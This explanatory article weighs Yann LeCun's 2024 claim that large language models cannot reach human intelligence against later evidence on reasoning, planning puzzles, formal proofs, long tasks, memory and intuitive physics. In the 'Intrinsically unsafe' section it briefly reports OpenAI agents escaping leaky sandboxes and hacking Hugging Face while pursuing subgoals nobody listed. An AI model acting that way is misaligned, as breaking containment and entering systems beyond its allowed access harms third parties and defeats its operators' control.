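# Yann LeCun's May 2024 claim that large language models will never reach human intelligence

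## What LeCun told the Financial Times, and the view he opposed

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for research on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). In May 2024 he was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He argued in the Financial Times article *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence* (22 May 2024) that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, lack several abilities that human intelligence requires, and that anyone who wants human-level machines should not rely on improving these models. His own laboratory was working on a different design.

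OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released its GPT-4o model the week before. Google had just shown Project Astra, an assistant that answers questions about live video and sound. Meta, LeCun's employer, had released a new language model, Llama 3, in April and was spending billions of dollars on the technology whose prospects he doubted.

### How a large language model works

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. LeCun went through the procedure in March 2024 with the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The network sees the text up to some point and has to predict what follows. It can never know exactly which token comes next, so it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. To write an answer, the program picks one token from that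 distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Engineers call this loop autoregressive generation. It amounts to treating the probability of a whole text as a product:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

After this first training, developers fine-tune the model. People write or rate answers to common kinds of question, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the good ones. In ordinary use, the network's internal settings then stay fixed, so what a user types affects the answer only as part of the text the network is currently processing.

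### Meta's two AI groups

Meta founded its research laboratory FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) in 2013 and hired leading academics for it. LeCun ran a team of about 500 people there. In early 2023 the company set up a second group, GenAI, under its chief product officer, Chris Cox. GenAI took many researchers and engineers from FAIR, led the work on Llama 3 and built it into Meta's products. According to the Financial Times, some insiders partly blamed FAIR's academic culture for Meta's late start in generative AI.

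LeCun described the split as a division of labour. GenAI worked on "the stuff that we have a clear path towards", while FAIR had turned to the longer-term goal of human-level AI, which he called "very much a scientific problem". FAIR's new purpose depended on the claim that LLMs would not be enough, so he had a professional stake in it. But he had published his alternative in 2022, before GenAI existed, so his opinion can't have come from the reorganisation.

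### The claims, and what would count against each

Most of the claims come from a single quoted sentence. They differ in strength, and some are much easier to refute than others.

- LLMs have a "very limited understanding of logic". This is a claim of degree, with no threshold. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, had praised Llama 3's reasoning. The newspaper's illustration was a system that infers a cold from a headache, sore throat and runny nose, but also considers allergies. LeCun replied that such output looks like reasoning to most people, "but mostly it's exploiting accumulated knowledge from lots of training data". Evidence against him would have to come from problems whose solutions the model could not have met in training.

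- They "do not understand the physical world". LeCun's usual argument compares quantities of data. An LLM trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second, which makes roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much. An LLM that reliably predicted what happens in unfamiliar physical situations would count against the claim, and one that could guide a robot through them would count more heavily.

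- They "do not have persistent memory", that is, information acquired in use and kept for later occasions. This describes how the models are built, and as a description of the bare network in 2024 it was right. A model that went on learning from its users and kept the lessons would refute it as a lasting limit. A separate file of notes, which the program pastes into the text before the model answers, is a harder case, because the product then remembers something and the network does not.

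- They "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term". Taken literally this is the boldest of the claims, since one reasonable definition that an LLM meets would be enough to defeat it. LeCun had supplied a definition himself the month before, in the Financial Times' *OpenAI and Meta ready new AI models capable of ‘reasoning’* (2024): a reasoning system "searches over possible answers", plans a sequence of actions and has a mental model of their effects. To Fridman he gave a technical ground as well. An LLM spends the same amount of computation on every token, so a hard question gets no more effort than an easy one with an answer of the same length. That argument has a gap, because a model that writes more tokens before it answers does spend more computation. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps, make use of exactly this.

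- They "cannot plan . . . hierarchically". Hierarchical planning means breaking a distant goal into subgoals, and those into smaller steps, down to single actions. LeCun's example in April was a journey from an office in Paris to one in New York, including the trip to the airport. An LLM that divided up an unfamiliar task in this way, carried it out and revised the plan when a step failed would count against him. Reciting a familiar itinerary would not: in January he had told TIME that LLMs "can't plan anything other than things they've been trained on", which already allows for some planning on familiar ground.

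- They answer accurately only if they have had the right training data, and are therefore "intrinsically unsafe". Only the last two words are a quotation.

The last of these rests on an argument LeCun made to Fridman. Suppose that each new token has a small chance e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones, and that these errors are independent. An answer of n tokens then stays acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand and n is 1,000, that probability is about 37%. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption", and it fails wherever a model can notice and correct a mistake. He also said that fine-tuning fixes the answers to perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining questions are too varied to cover and the system may answer them with nonsense. A single failure on a strange prompt is weak evidence for this, because people also fail on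 strange questions. A better test is how often models fail on unfamiliar prompts, and whether newer models fail less often.

LeCun also conceded that LLMs "are very useful despite their limitations", so commercial success, or having hundreds of millions of users, is not evidence against his claim.

### "Never", "ten years", "LLM" and "human-level"

The Financial Times was paraphrasing LeCun in two of the best-remembered parts of the interview, where it wrote that LLMs "would never achieve the ability to reason and plan like humans" and that his alternative could take 10 years. He made a claim close to the first in his own words at a Meta event in London in April, but attached a condition. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024), he said that because most human knowledge is not language, "those systems can never reach human-level intelligence — unless you change the architecture".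 He added that an LLM is "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to that level. In January he had said, without using the word "never", that LLMs "are not a path towards human-level intelligence".

He told Fridman that getting all the missing pieces to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more". But he did not doubt that machines would eventually reach human intelligence. "It's only a question of time", he said at the London event, as Griffin reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ explains why today’s artificial intelligence ‘sucks’*.

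LeCun's claim has no deadline, so it can be disproved but never conclusively confirmed. If LLMs fall short in 2026, or in 2036, a defender of LLMs can still say that the next one will succeed. Failures can make the claim more plausible, particularly if they persist while the models improve at everything else. LeCun has not withdrawn the claim. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he again told the Financial Times that LLMs are a dead end for superintelligence.

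The phrase "unless you change the architecture" matters more, because people disagree about when a changed LLM stops being one. Narrowly defined, an LLM is a network that trains on text alone and predicts the next token, but the term can also cover any system built around such a network, including systems with images, tools and further training. LeCun told Fridman that the models with added vision were "basically hacks", which suggests that in early 2024 he still counted them as LLMs. He has been less consistent about reasoning models. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he said that systems that generate many candidate answers and have a second network pick the best "are no longer pure LLMs", but he later called systems of this kind LLMs with "a very primitive form" of search.

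Others have also disagreed about whether reasoning models are LLMs. In December 2024, the programmer Simon Willison doubted that OpenAI's o1 and o3 still qualified, because they involved much more than next-token prediction. The programmer who writes as antirez called another reasoning model, R1, "a vanilla LLM in its fundamental structure".

The narrow reading makes LeCun's claim hard to refute but not very interesting, because companies were already extending the text-only design when he spoke. His prediction to Fridman is a fairer test. He said that many systems would learn to plan their answers over the next few years, and that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs. If systems that still write one token after another acquire the missing abilities, that prediction was wrong, whatever the systems are called.

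LeCun prefers the term "human-level AI" to the more common "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because he thinks human intelligence is specialised and not general at all. He defined human-level AI to Manyika as having all the capabilities of humans and perhaps exceeding them in some domains. He measures it by everyday skills, noting in slides for a March 2024 lecture at Harvard that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and any 10-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one go (LeCun, 2024). By this standard, a machine that beat every mathematician but could not learn to load a dishwasher would still fall short. Someone who defines AGI as a machine that can do most intellectual work could say the same machine had reached the goal.

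### The opposing view in 2024

The Financial Times contrasted LeCun's claim with the view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that LLMs are "a vital step" towards AGI. This is weaker than the claim that LLMs alone will reach AGI, which Altman had already denied. In November 2023, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*, he told students in Cambridge that "we need another breakthrough". He thought that a system that learns to imitate human text would not discover new physics, an ability he considered essential to superintelligence. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard concluded that Altman and LeCun agreed that current LLMs were not enough (recorded in Willison 2023).

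They disagreed about what to do next. Altman wanted to continue with OpenAI's approach. He said in Cambridge that the peak of the hill OpenAI was on was "still pretty far away", and that with enough of a push "maybe all this other stuff emerged". At MIT in May 2024, MIT News reported, he said he wanted the next GPT models to be "the best reasoning engine possible". By July OpenAI had an internal scale of progress towards AGI that placed "reasoners" directly after chatbots, as Axios described in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). Joelle Pineau, vice-president of AI research at LeCun's own company, Meta, held much the same view. Kondaliya (2024), in *OpenAI and Meta set to unveil AI models capable of reasoning*, quoted her as saying that Meta was trying to get its models not just to talk but to "actually" reason, plan and "have memory". LeCun listed nearly the same missing abilities,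 but Pineau expected to add them to the models that he wanted to leave behind.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took a position between the two. At an event in London the same week, he said that language models "didn't understand the spatial context you're in", which limits their usefulness. In Patel's February interview *Demis Hassabis*, he had called large models "clearly a necessary, but probably insufficient component of an AGI system", and wanted to add planning and search on top of them, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. He said about half of DeepMind's effort went into scale and half into new designs.

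Hassabis also gave the best reason to doubt LeCun's premise about language. He was surprised by how much of a model of the world can be built from text alone. He suggested that language may contain more grounding in reality than linguists had thought, and that the people who rate a model's answers may pass on some of their own grounding. When Fridman pressed LeCun on a similar point, LeCun replied that people don't write down what everyone already knows, so most of what a baby learns about objects never appears in text. Hassabis called the limits of scaling an empirical question and said, "I think we should just test it."

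The newspaper also quoted people who doubted LeCun's alternative, which was to build systems that learn how the world works, partly by predicting what happens in video. FAIR called this world modelling. Aron Culotta, a computer scientist at Tulane University, said that common sense had long been "a thorn in the side of AI" and that causality was hard to teach to models. A former Meta employee called the project "vague fluff", and a current one said that FAIR had yet to prove itself a true rival to DeepMind. Two of these three critics are anonymous, and Culotta was describing the difficulty of the problem more than criticizing LeCun's approach. LeCun acknowledged much of the uncertainty himself, saying that FAIR was trying several ideas and "we can't tell which one will succeed". Even if all of them failed, that would not show that LLMs can reach human intelligence.

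## Logic, reasoning and planning

LeCun's technical case against reasoning in LLMs starts from the fixed amount of computation they use for each token. He made the point again in September 2026, in a keynote at the computer-vision conference ECCV. According to 雷峰网's edited Chinese transcript, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he said that while the network produces a single token, no reasoning or thinking happens inside it, only a passive reaction to the input.

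A model can get around the fixed amount of computation per token by writing more tokens. If the network has L layers, one pass can carry out at most about L steps that depend on each other. Writing 1,000 intermediate tokens takes 1,000 passes, and each pass can read what the earlier ones wrote, so the whole calculation can be up to about 1,000 × L steps deep. LeCun accepts this, and in the same keynote he described chain of thought, in which a model writes many more tokens than the answer needs, as a way LLMs make up for the missing faculty. Whether a long chain of steps stays correct is a separate question.

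### Do errors compound?

LeCun argues that errors compound as an autoregressive model generates text, so longer answers are less likely to be correct. If each token independently has probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. LeCun put the formula on a slide at Harvard in March 2024 under the words "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", and added that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In an earlier thread, preserved on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he allowed that training can reduce e but said it can't eliminate the problem. The solution would be a fluent model that isn't autoregressive. He was still presenting the argument at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC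 Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The argument's algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) concedes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but its assumptions about errors are doubtful.

One assumption is that every token carries the same independent risk of error. But the preceding text almost determines most tokens, such as the end of a word or a closing bracket, and only a few involve a real choice. If 10 of 1,000 tokens involve a choice with a 1% risk of error each, and the rest are safe, the answer is correct about 90% of the time.

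The assumption that errors cannot be repaired matters more. Fridman had asked LeCun whether the process might correct itself, an objection that Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, calls "completely reasonable". Suppose a chain of thought goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each token, but once wrong gets back on track with probability 0.1 at each token. In the long run it is on track 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) of the time, or about 91%, and this figure no longer falls with length. Miranda argues that algebra cannot settle whether the model with repair or the one without it is right, and that someone has to measure which fits the systems people actually run. Many of these systems include a verifier, a program that checks the output.

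A forum reply, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, disputes a different step of LeCun's argument. It grants that any mismatch between a model and the text it learned from makes long outputs exponentially less likely as samples of human writing. But text can be very unlike what a person would have written without being incoherent or false, and the argument requires it to be false.

### Planning puzzles before and after reasoning models

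LeCun also held that the models' apparent reasoning is mostly accumulated knowledge. Researchers can test this by changing a problem's vocabulary while keeping its logic. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University did this in PlanBench, a planning benchmark they presented in 2023.

Its core is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a single hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks. The model reads the rules, the starting position and the goal, and writes a list of actions. A conventional program then checks whether the list works. A second version, "Mystery Blocksworld", uses the same puzzles but gives the actions misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block and "succumb" for putting one down. A system that reasons from the stated rules should do about equally well on both.

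*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the leading models on 600 puzzles of each kind. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary puzzles, and Meta's Llama 3.1, the best of the standard LLMs, solved about 63%. None of the standard LLMs reached 5% on the disguised puzzles. LeCun therefore had good evidence for his claim when he spoke in May 2024, since the models' success depended heavily on familiar words.

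That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. Developers train such a model on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Attempts that include checking and backtracking succeed more often, so the model learns to do both. In terms of the error argument, training makes errors less likely and recovery more likely, although the model still writes one token at a time.

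On PlanBench, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it puzzles with more blocks that took 20 to 40 steps to solve, and it solved only about 24% of them. A conventional planning program solved every Blocksworld puzzle in the test, usually in under a second.

A year later, the models had mostly closed the gap with conventional planners. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp) used harder tasks from an international planning competition to compare three reasoning models with LAMA, an established planner that searches explicitly through possible actions. GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA. All three models did worse when the names were scrambled, though the drop was smaller than in earlier studies. In late 2025 the models therefore still depended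 somewhat on familiar words, but far too little to support LeCun's statement that they "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term".

However, these puzzles don't settle the claim about hierarchical planning, because a Blocksworld plan is a list of moves all at the same level of detail.

### Two proofs

Mathematics is a better test of the claim about logic, because a proof of an open problem can't be in the training data.

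On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The agents produced a computer-checked proof that they don't, because the speeds can become infinite under a smooth outside force. The agents needed 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?*, another Live Science article from that month.

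How much of this was human work is disputed. People chose the problem and built the system. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started from a human idea, but they still had to turn it into a complete proof, which takes a good deal of logic.

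Alpöge was also central to the other result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's model Claude and released on 20 November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the simplest version, which is that the number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), and the deviation is never much larger than √n.

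The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every logical step. A day later the Lean community certified it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, the community's shared library of mathematics.
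- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separate proof checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof of their own that they can't accept a false one.

This proof had much more human guidance than OpenAI reports for Navier–Stokes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the right analogous situation. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, the argument needs a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge expected that length to make other mathematicians "fall out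 of their chairs".

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he writes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found the proof without an exceptional mathematician guiding it for months. He adds that the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib, more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over years, and that few other fields have anything similar. He also argues that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics but hard in medicine, business or robotics. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but did not generalise to much else.

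Marcus is persuasive about generality. The point about guidance is a weaker defence of LeCun, who claimed that LLMs have a "very limited understanding of logic", not that they need a collaborator. By Alpöge's account, the human supplied the direction and the model supplied much of the hardest reasoning. Other results needed less help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* article that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

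Torres also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. LeCun was therefore right that these systems exploit a huge store of accumulated knowledge, but wrong to treat that as an alternative to reasoning. Human mathematicians also use what they have read, and nobody had combined this knowledge in this way before.

The length of the proof also bears on compounding error. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake that nobody could repair, the chance that all 17 million lines were correct would be about four in a hundred million. Claude and Alpöge succeeded because Lean reports mistakes, which can then be fixed. A defender of LeCun can reply that Lean did the correcting and that the network alone would have failed. That seems plausible to many people and is consistent with Marcus's point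 about verification. But the network wrote the steps that passed, autoregressively and without the major redesign that LeCun had said was necessary.

### Long tasks

A machine can check every step of a proof, but most other work can't be checked so fully. For that work, the most cited measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

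LeCun's formula gives one way to interpret these numbers. If failures occur at a constant rate, a one-hour horizon means a 50% chance of failure per hour of human work, and a 27-hour horizon means about 2.5%. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. Longer tasks are still harder, as LeCun would expect. But he argued that training could reduce e without solving the problem, and the difference between reducing e and solving the problem matters much less in practice when the failure rate halves every few months.

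Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a less favourable result the same month. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the output by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also ranked their own output above better work by people.

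The two results are compatible. METR's headline figure covers tasks with checkable answers, where a model can find out that it has failed and try again. Much of Epoch's work offers no such check, and the models tended to stop too early on it.

Neither group set out to measure hierarchical planning, and METR scores only the outcome of a task, not how the model reached it. But a model probably could not finish a 27-hour software task without dividing it into parts and revising the division when something breaks, so the result counts against LeCun if planning means behaviour of that kind. Epoch's finding about first attempts counts in his favour, since revising a plan is part of planning well. LeCun's own definition is more specific. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he explained that a planner predicts the state of the world that would follow from an imagined action, and does this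 at several levels, from the journey down to the muscle movements. Software tasks do not include that lowest level. The claim that the models "cannot plan hierarchically" now looks wrong as a description of what they achieve on computer work, but these tests do not settle whether it is true of what happens inside them or of bodies in the physical world.

### LeCun's answer

At ECCV, LeCun acknowledged that AI can write code, do mathematics, pass the bar exam and win mathematics olympiads. He explained that code and mathematics are sequences of discrete symbols, which a network can learn to predict, while video and sensor readings are continuous, high-dimensional and noisy. He said that training on text alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, however high the scores in mathematics and coding.

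He also described intelligence as how quickly a system learns new tasks, ideally without practice, and how wide a range of tasks it can learn this way. He considers a system that completes a task because developers trained it for that task to be applying a recipe, which he does not count as intelligence.

After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk announced on X that superintelligence had arrived. According to the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026), LeCun replied that he had just learned that we have superintelligence but still no fully self-driving cars. *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026), on the French site Numerama, summarized this as "une drôle de superintelligence" (an odd sort of superintelligence).

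This is a fair reply to Musk, and it fits what LeCun said in 2024 about human-level AI, which he had always measured by everyday skills such as driving. But it does not defend the claims about logic and reasoning, which had no exception for symbols. In May 2024 he said that LLMs could not reason "in any reasonable definition of the term". By September 2026 the claim was that they do not reason within a single token and that chain of thought compensates for this. That is much narrower, and someone who believed that LLMs would learn to reason could accept it.

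His distinction between recipes and intelligence doesn't save the older claim either, because nobody had a recipe for the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun could say that the model had practised proofs in general, though not this one, while a child who clears a table for the first time has had no such training. The disagreement is then about how much practice a learner needs. People and current models do differ in that, but it isn't a difference in whether they can reason.

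### "Intrinsically unsafe"

The Financial Times also reported LeCun's view that LLMs answer accurately only when they have had the right training data and are therefore "intrinsically unsafe". The proofs refute the claim about training data if it means that a model can't be right about anything new. It holds up better as the weaker claim that models are less reliable on unfamiliar work that no program can check, where Epoch's graders found that the models overrate their own output.

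LeCun had put the second half more strongly on his Harvard slide, writing that LLMs "are not controllable" and that nobody can make them factual or non-toxic. In October 2026, he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about a series of incidents with AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do," he said. He described the sandboxes, the closed-off computer environments that were supposed to contain the agents, as "leaky and horribly designed", and called the incidents "totally preventable".

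The two views are compatible, just as a chainsaw can be intrinsically unsafe even though most chainsaw accidents are preventable. On this reading, LeCun means that an LLM has no internal guarantee of good behaviour, so its operators have to build the safety around it. But his emphasis has changed considerably. In 2024 he attributed the danger to the model's design and thought only a different design would remove it, whereas in 2026 he blamed the operators and thought better engineering would be enough.

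The remark is also hard to reconcile with his view of planning. If the agents that got out of a sandbox and into another company's systems were doing what they had been asked to do, they were also choosing subgoals that nobody had listed for them, and doing it well enough to cause a security incident.

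## Persistent memory and the physical world

In 2024 LeCun also claimed that LLMs have no persistent memory and do not understand the physical world. The proofs and software tasks are weak evidence on either point, since a system can do both without remembering past users or ever handling a physical object.

### Where a fact can be kept

A product built on an LLM can keep information in three places:

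- The weights are the network's internal settings, which stay fixed in ordinary use. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update them centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation.
- The context window is the text the network can process at once, including the user's messages and the model's own answers. A new conversation starts with a new, nearly empty window.
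- An outside store is a file or database. A program saves notes there, searches them later and pastes what it finds into the context window.

Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that she is allergic to penicillin. On Friday she asks whether she can take the amoxicillin her dentist prescribed. To answer well, the assistant needs to know that amoxicillin is a penicillin, which is in its weights because many training texts mention it. It also needs to know about her allergy, which appears only in Monday's conversation.

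If she continues that conversation on Friday, even a bare LLM can warn her, because the allergy is still in the context window. If she opens a new one, the bare LLM has no record of the allergy. A product with an outside store can save a note on Monday, retrieve it on Friday and put it in the context window with her question. The network itself doesn't change between the two days, so if she deletes the note, the product loses the information about her allergy.

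OpenAI began testing a store of this kind in ChatGPT in February 2024, three months before LeCun's interview. His claim about memory was therefore correct for the network itself but already becoming outdated for ChatGPT as a product. He can't easily object that an outside store isn't real memory, because the design he published in 2022 also has a separate memory module that the rest of the system writes to and reads from.

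### How well the stores work

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) distinguishes reading a long text in one pass from persistent memory, which requires repeatedly saving and retrieving information. A model that reads well can still fail at tasks that need persistent memory, because the program may never retrieve the right note for it.

*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) traces one question from LongMemEval-S, a test with 500 questions, each about a history of roughly 40 to 60 chat sessions. The question is "How many different doctors did I visit?" The answer, three, depends on three of the 45 sessions in that history. A simple search missed all three sessions, and the model replied that the history recorded no doctor visits. A broader search found them, but the model then had to work out that two mentions of a Dr Patel meant the same person and that a colonoscopy the user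 was only considering did not count.

Systems with good search now score close to the maximum on this test. *Chronos* (2026) reports 95.6%, and Chanhnourack's system got 479 and 475 of the 500 questions right in two runs. Differences this small mean little, because three grades changed when the same model graded one set of answers again, and because Chanhnourack had used all 500 questions while developing the system.

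Work histories are harder for memory systems to use than chats. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a memory system can learn what an experienced colleague knows about a workplace's software, such as where a setting is or which step usually fails, from histories of up to 115 million tokens. The best system, which kept the histories as files and had a coding agent search them, answered 72.5% of the questions. The best conventional retrieval system answered 48.5%, and no model answered more than 14.1% without the history.

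### Learning on the job

Remembering an allergy is easier for an AI system than getting better at a job. Researchers call the second ability continual learning, which means improving through use without losing old skills.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave models series of related tasks in six areas, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one series, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and halfway through, the names change. The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

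gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window, had a gain of 25.4%. That gain would raise a score of 40 out of 100 without experience to about 55 with it. Most of the dedicated memory systems did worse, and models often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback had exposed them. Newer models may do better, since the strongest in this test date from the spring of 2026.

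Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, directly compared written notes with changes to the weights. They used puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. After 200 puzzles, they froze each system and measured how much less help it needed than an identical system without the experience. On kinds of puzzle the system had never seen, notes reduced the help needed by little or nothing, while training the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reduced it by 29%. This is good evidence that skill, unlike a single fact, is hard to store in written notes. But the small model learned by imitating a larger one that had expert instructions. Variants that learned without this teacher failed, and a deployed assistant usually doesn't have one.

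Changing the weights also damages what they already hold, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 20 invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the training repeated each fact in fixed wording, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%. Putting the fact in the prompt gave 91%, though under more lenient marking. This explains why products store facts like the penicillin allergy in notes.

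The forgetting may be partly curable. O'Neill and colleagues found that facts the model could no longer use still left traces in its probabilities. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) locates much of the damage in the part of the network that gives each token its final score. Training on new text repeatedly lowers the scores of tokens that don't occur in it, and the standard training algorithm magnifies these small changes. Changing the algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters.

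LeCun's claim about memory therefore still holds for the network, which does not learn from its users during use. The claim is false for products that only need to recall what someone told them. It remains largely true for learning a job through practice, although the work on updating weights makes this limitation look more like an unsolved engineering problem than a permanent one.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

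LeCun's main argument about the physical world is still the comparison between a language model's text and a young child's vision. He made it at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported, and again in an interview that November. The Chinese report IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives the November figures. At the upper end of his estimate for the text, they work out as follows:

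text: 30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

雷峰网's transcript of his September talk at ECCV gives 60,000 waking hours instead. That must be an error, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours, and the transcript's total of 10¹⁴ fits 16,000.

In 2024, LeCun estimated that a child takes in 50 times as much data as a large language model is trained on. His estimates now put the two amounts level. He draws the same conclusion from both comparisons, saying in November that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, so the conclusion can't depend on the ratio.

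Even if a child and a language model took in the same number of bytes, that would not support LeCun's claim. Bytes measure storage, and what a child sees at one moment is nearly identical to what it saw a moment before. At 2 megabytes per second, a baby who stares at a blank ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 24,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. A defender of LeCun can answer that children learn regularities through repetition, for example that cups fall whenever someone lets go of them. That may be right, but counting bytes doesn't show what kind of data teaches physics.

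People who are blind from birth are a stronger objection. They get almost none of those 10¹⁴ bytes and still reach full human intelligence, so large amounts of visual data can't be necessary. But their case doesn't show that text is enough, because blind children still handle objects, move around, hear where things are and learn what happens when they drop them. The objection therefore defeats LeCun's calculation but not his broader idea that intelligence needs experience of the world.

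The conclusion also applies to fewer and fewer systems, because the leading models now train on images as well as text, and often on video. "Never from text alone" could be true without settling what these models can do. If a lack of visual data were the whole problem, they should have begun to understand the physical world. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that visual data may not be enough either.

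### Tests of intuitive physics

Babies are a demanding comparison because they seem to know from about three and a half months that a hidden object still exists, according to experiments summarised in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026). Psychologists test this by showing babies possible and impossible events and timing how long they look, because babies look longer at what surprises them.

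*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which came from FAIR, then LeCun's laboratory, adapted the method for machines. The paper's 1,416 short, realistic animations test whether a model expects objects to continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. In one set, a rolling ball can bounce back only if a brick is in its way, and can roll straight on only if there is no brick, so a model can't succeed by learning that one kind of movement always looks wrong.

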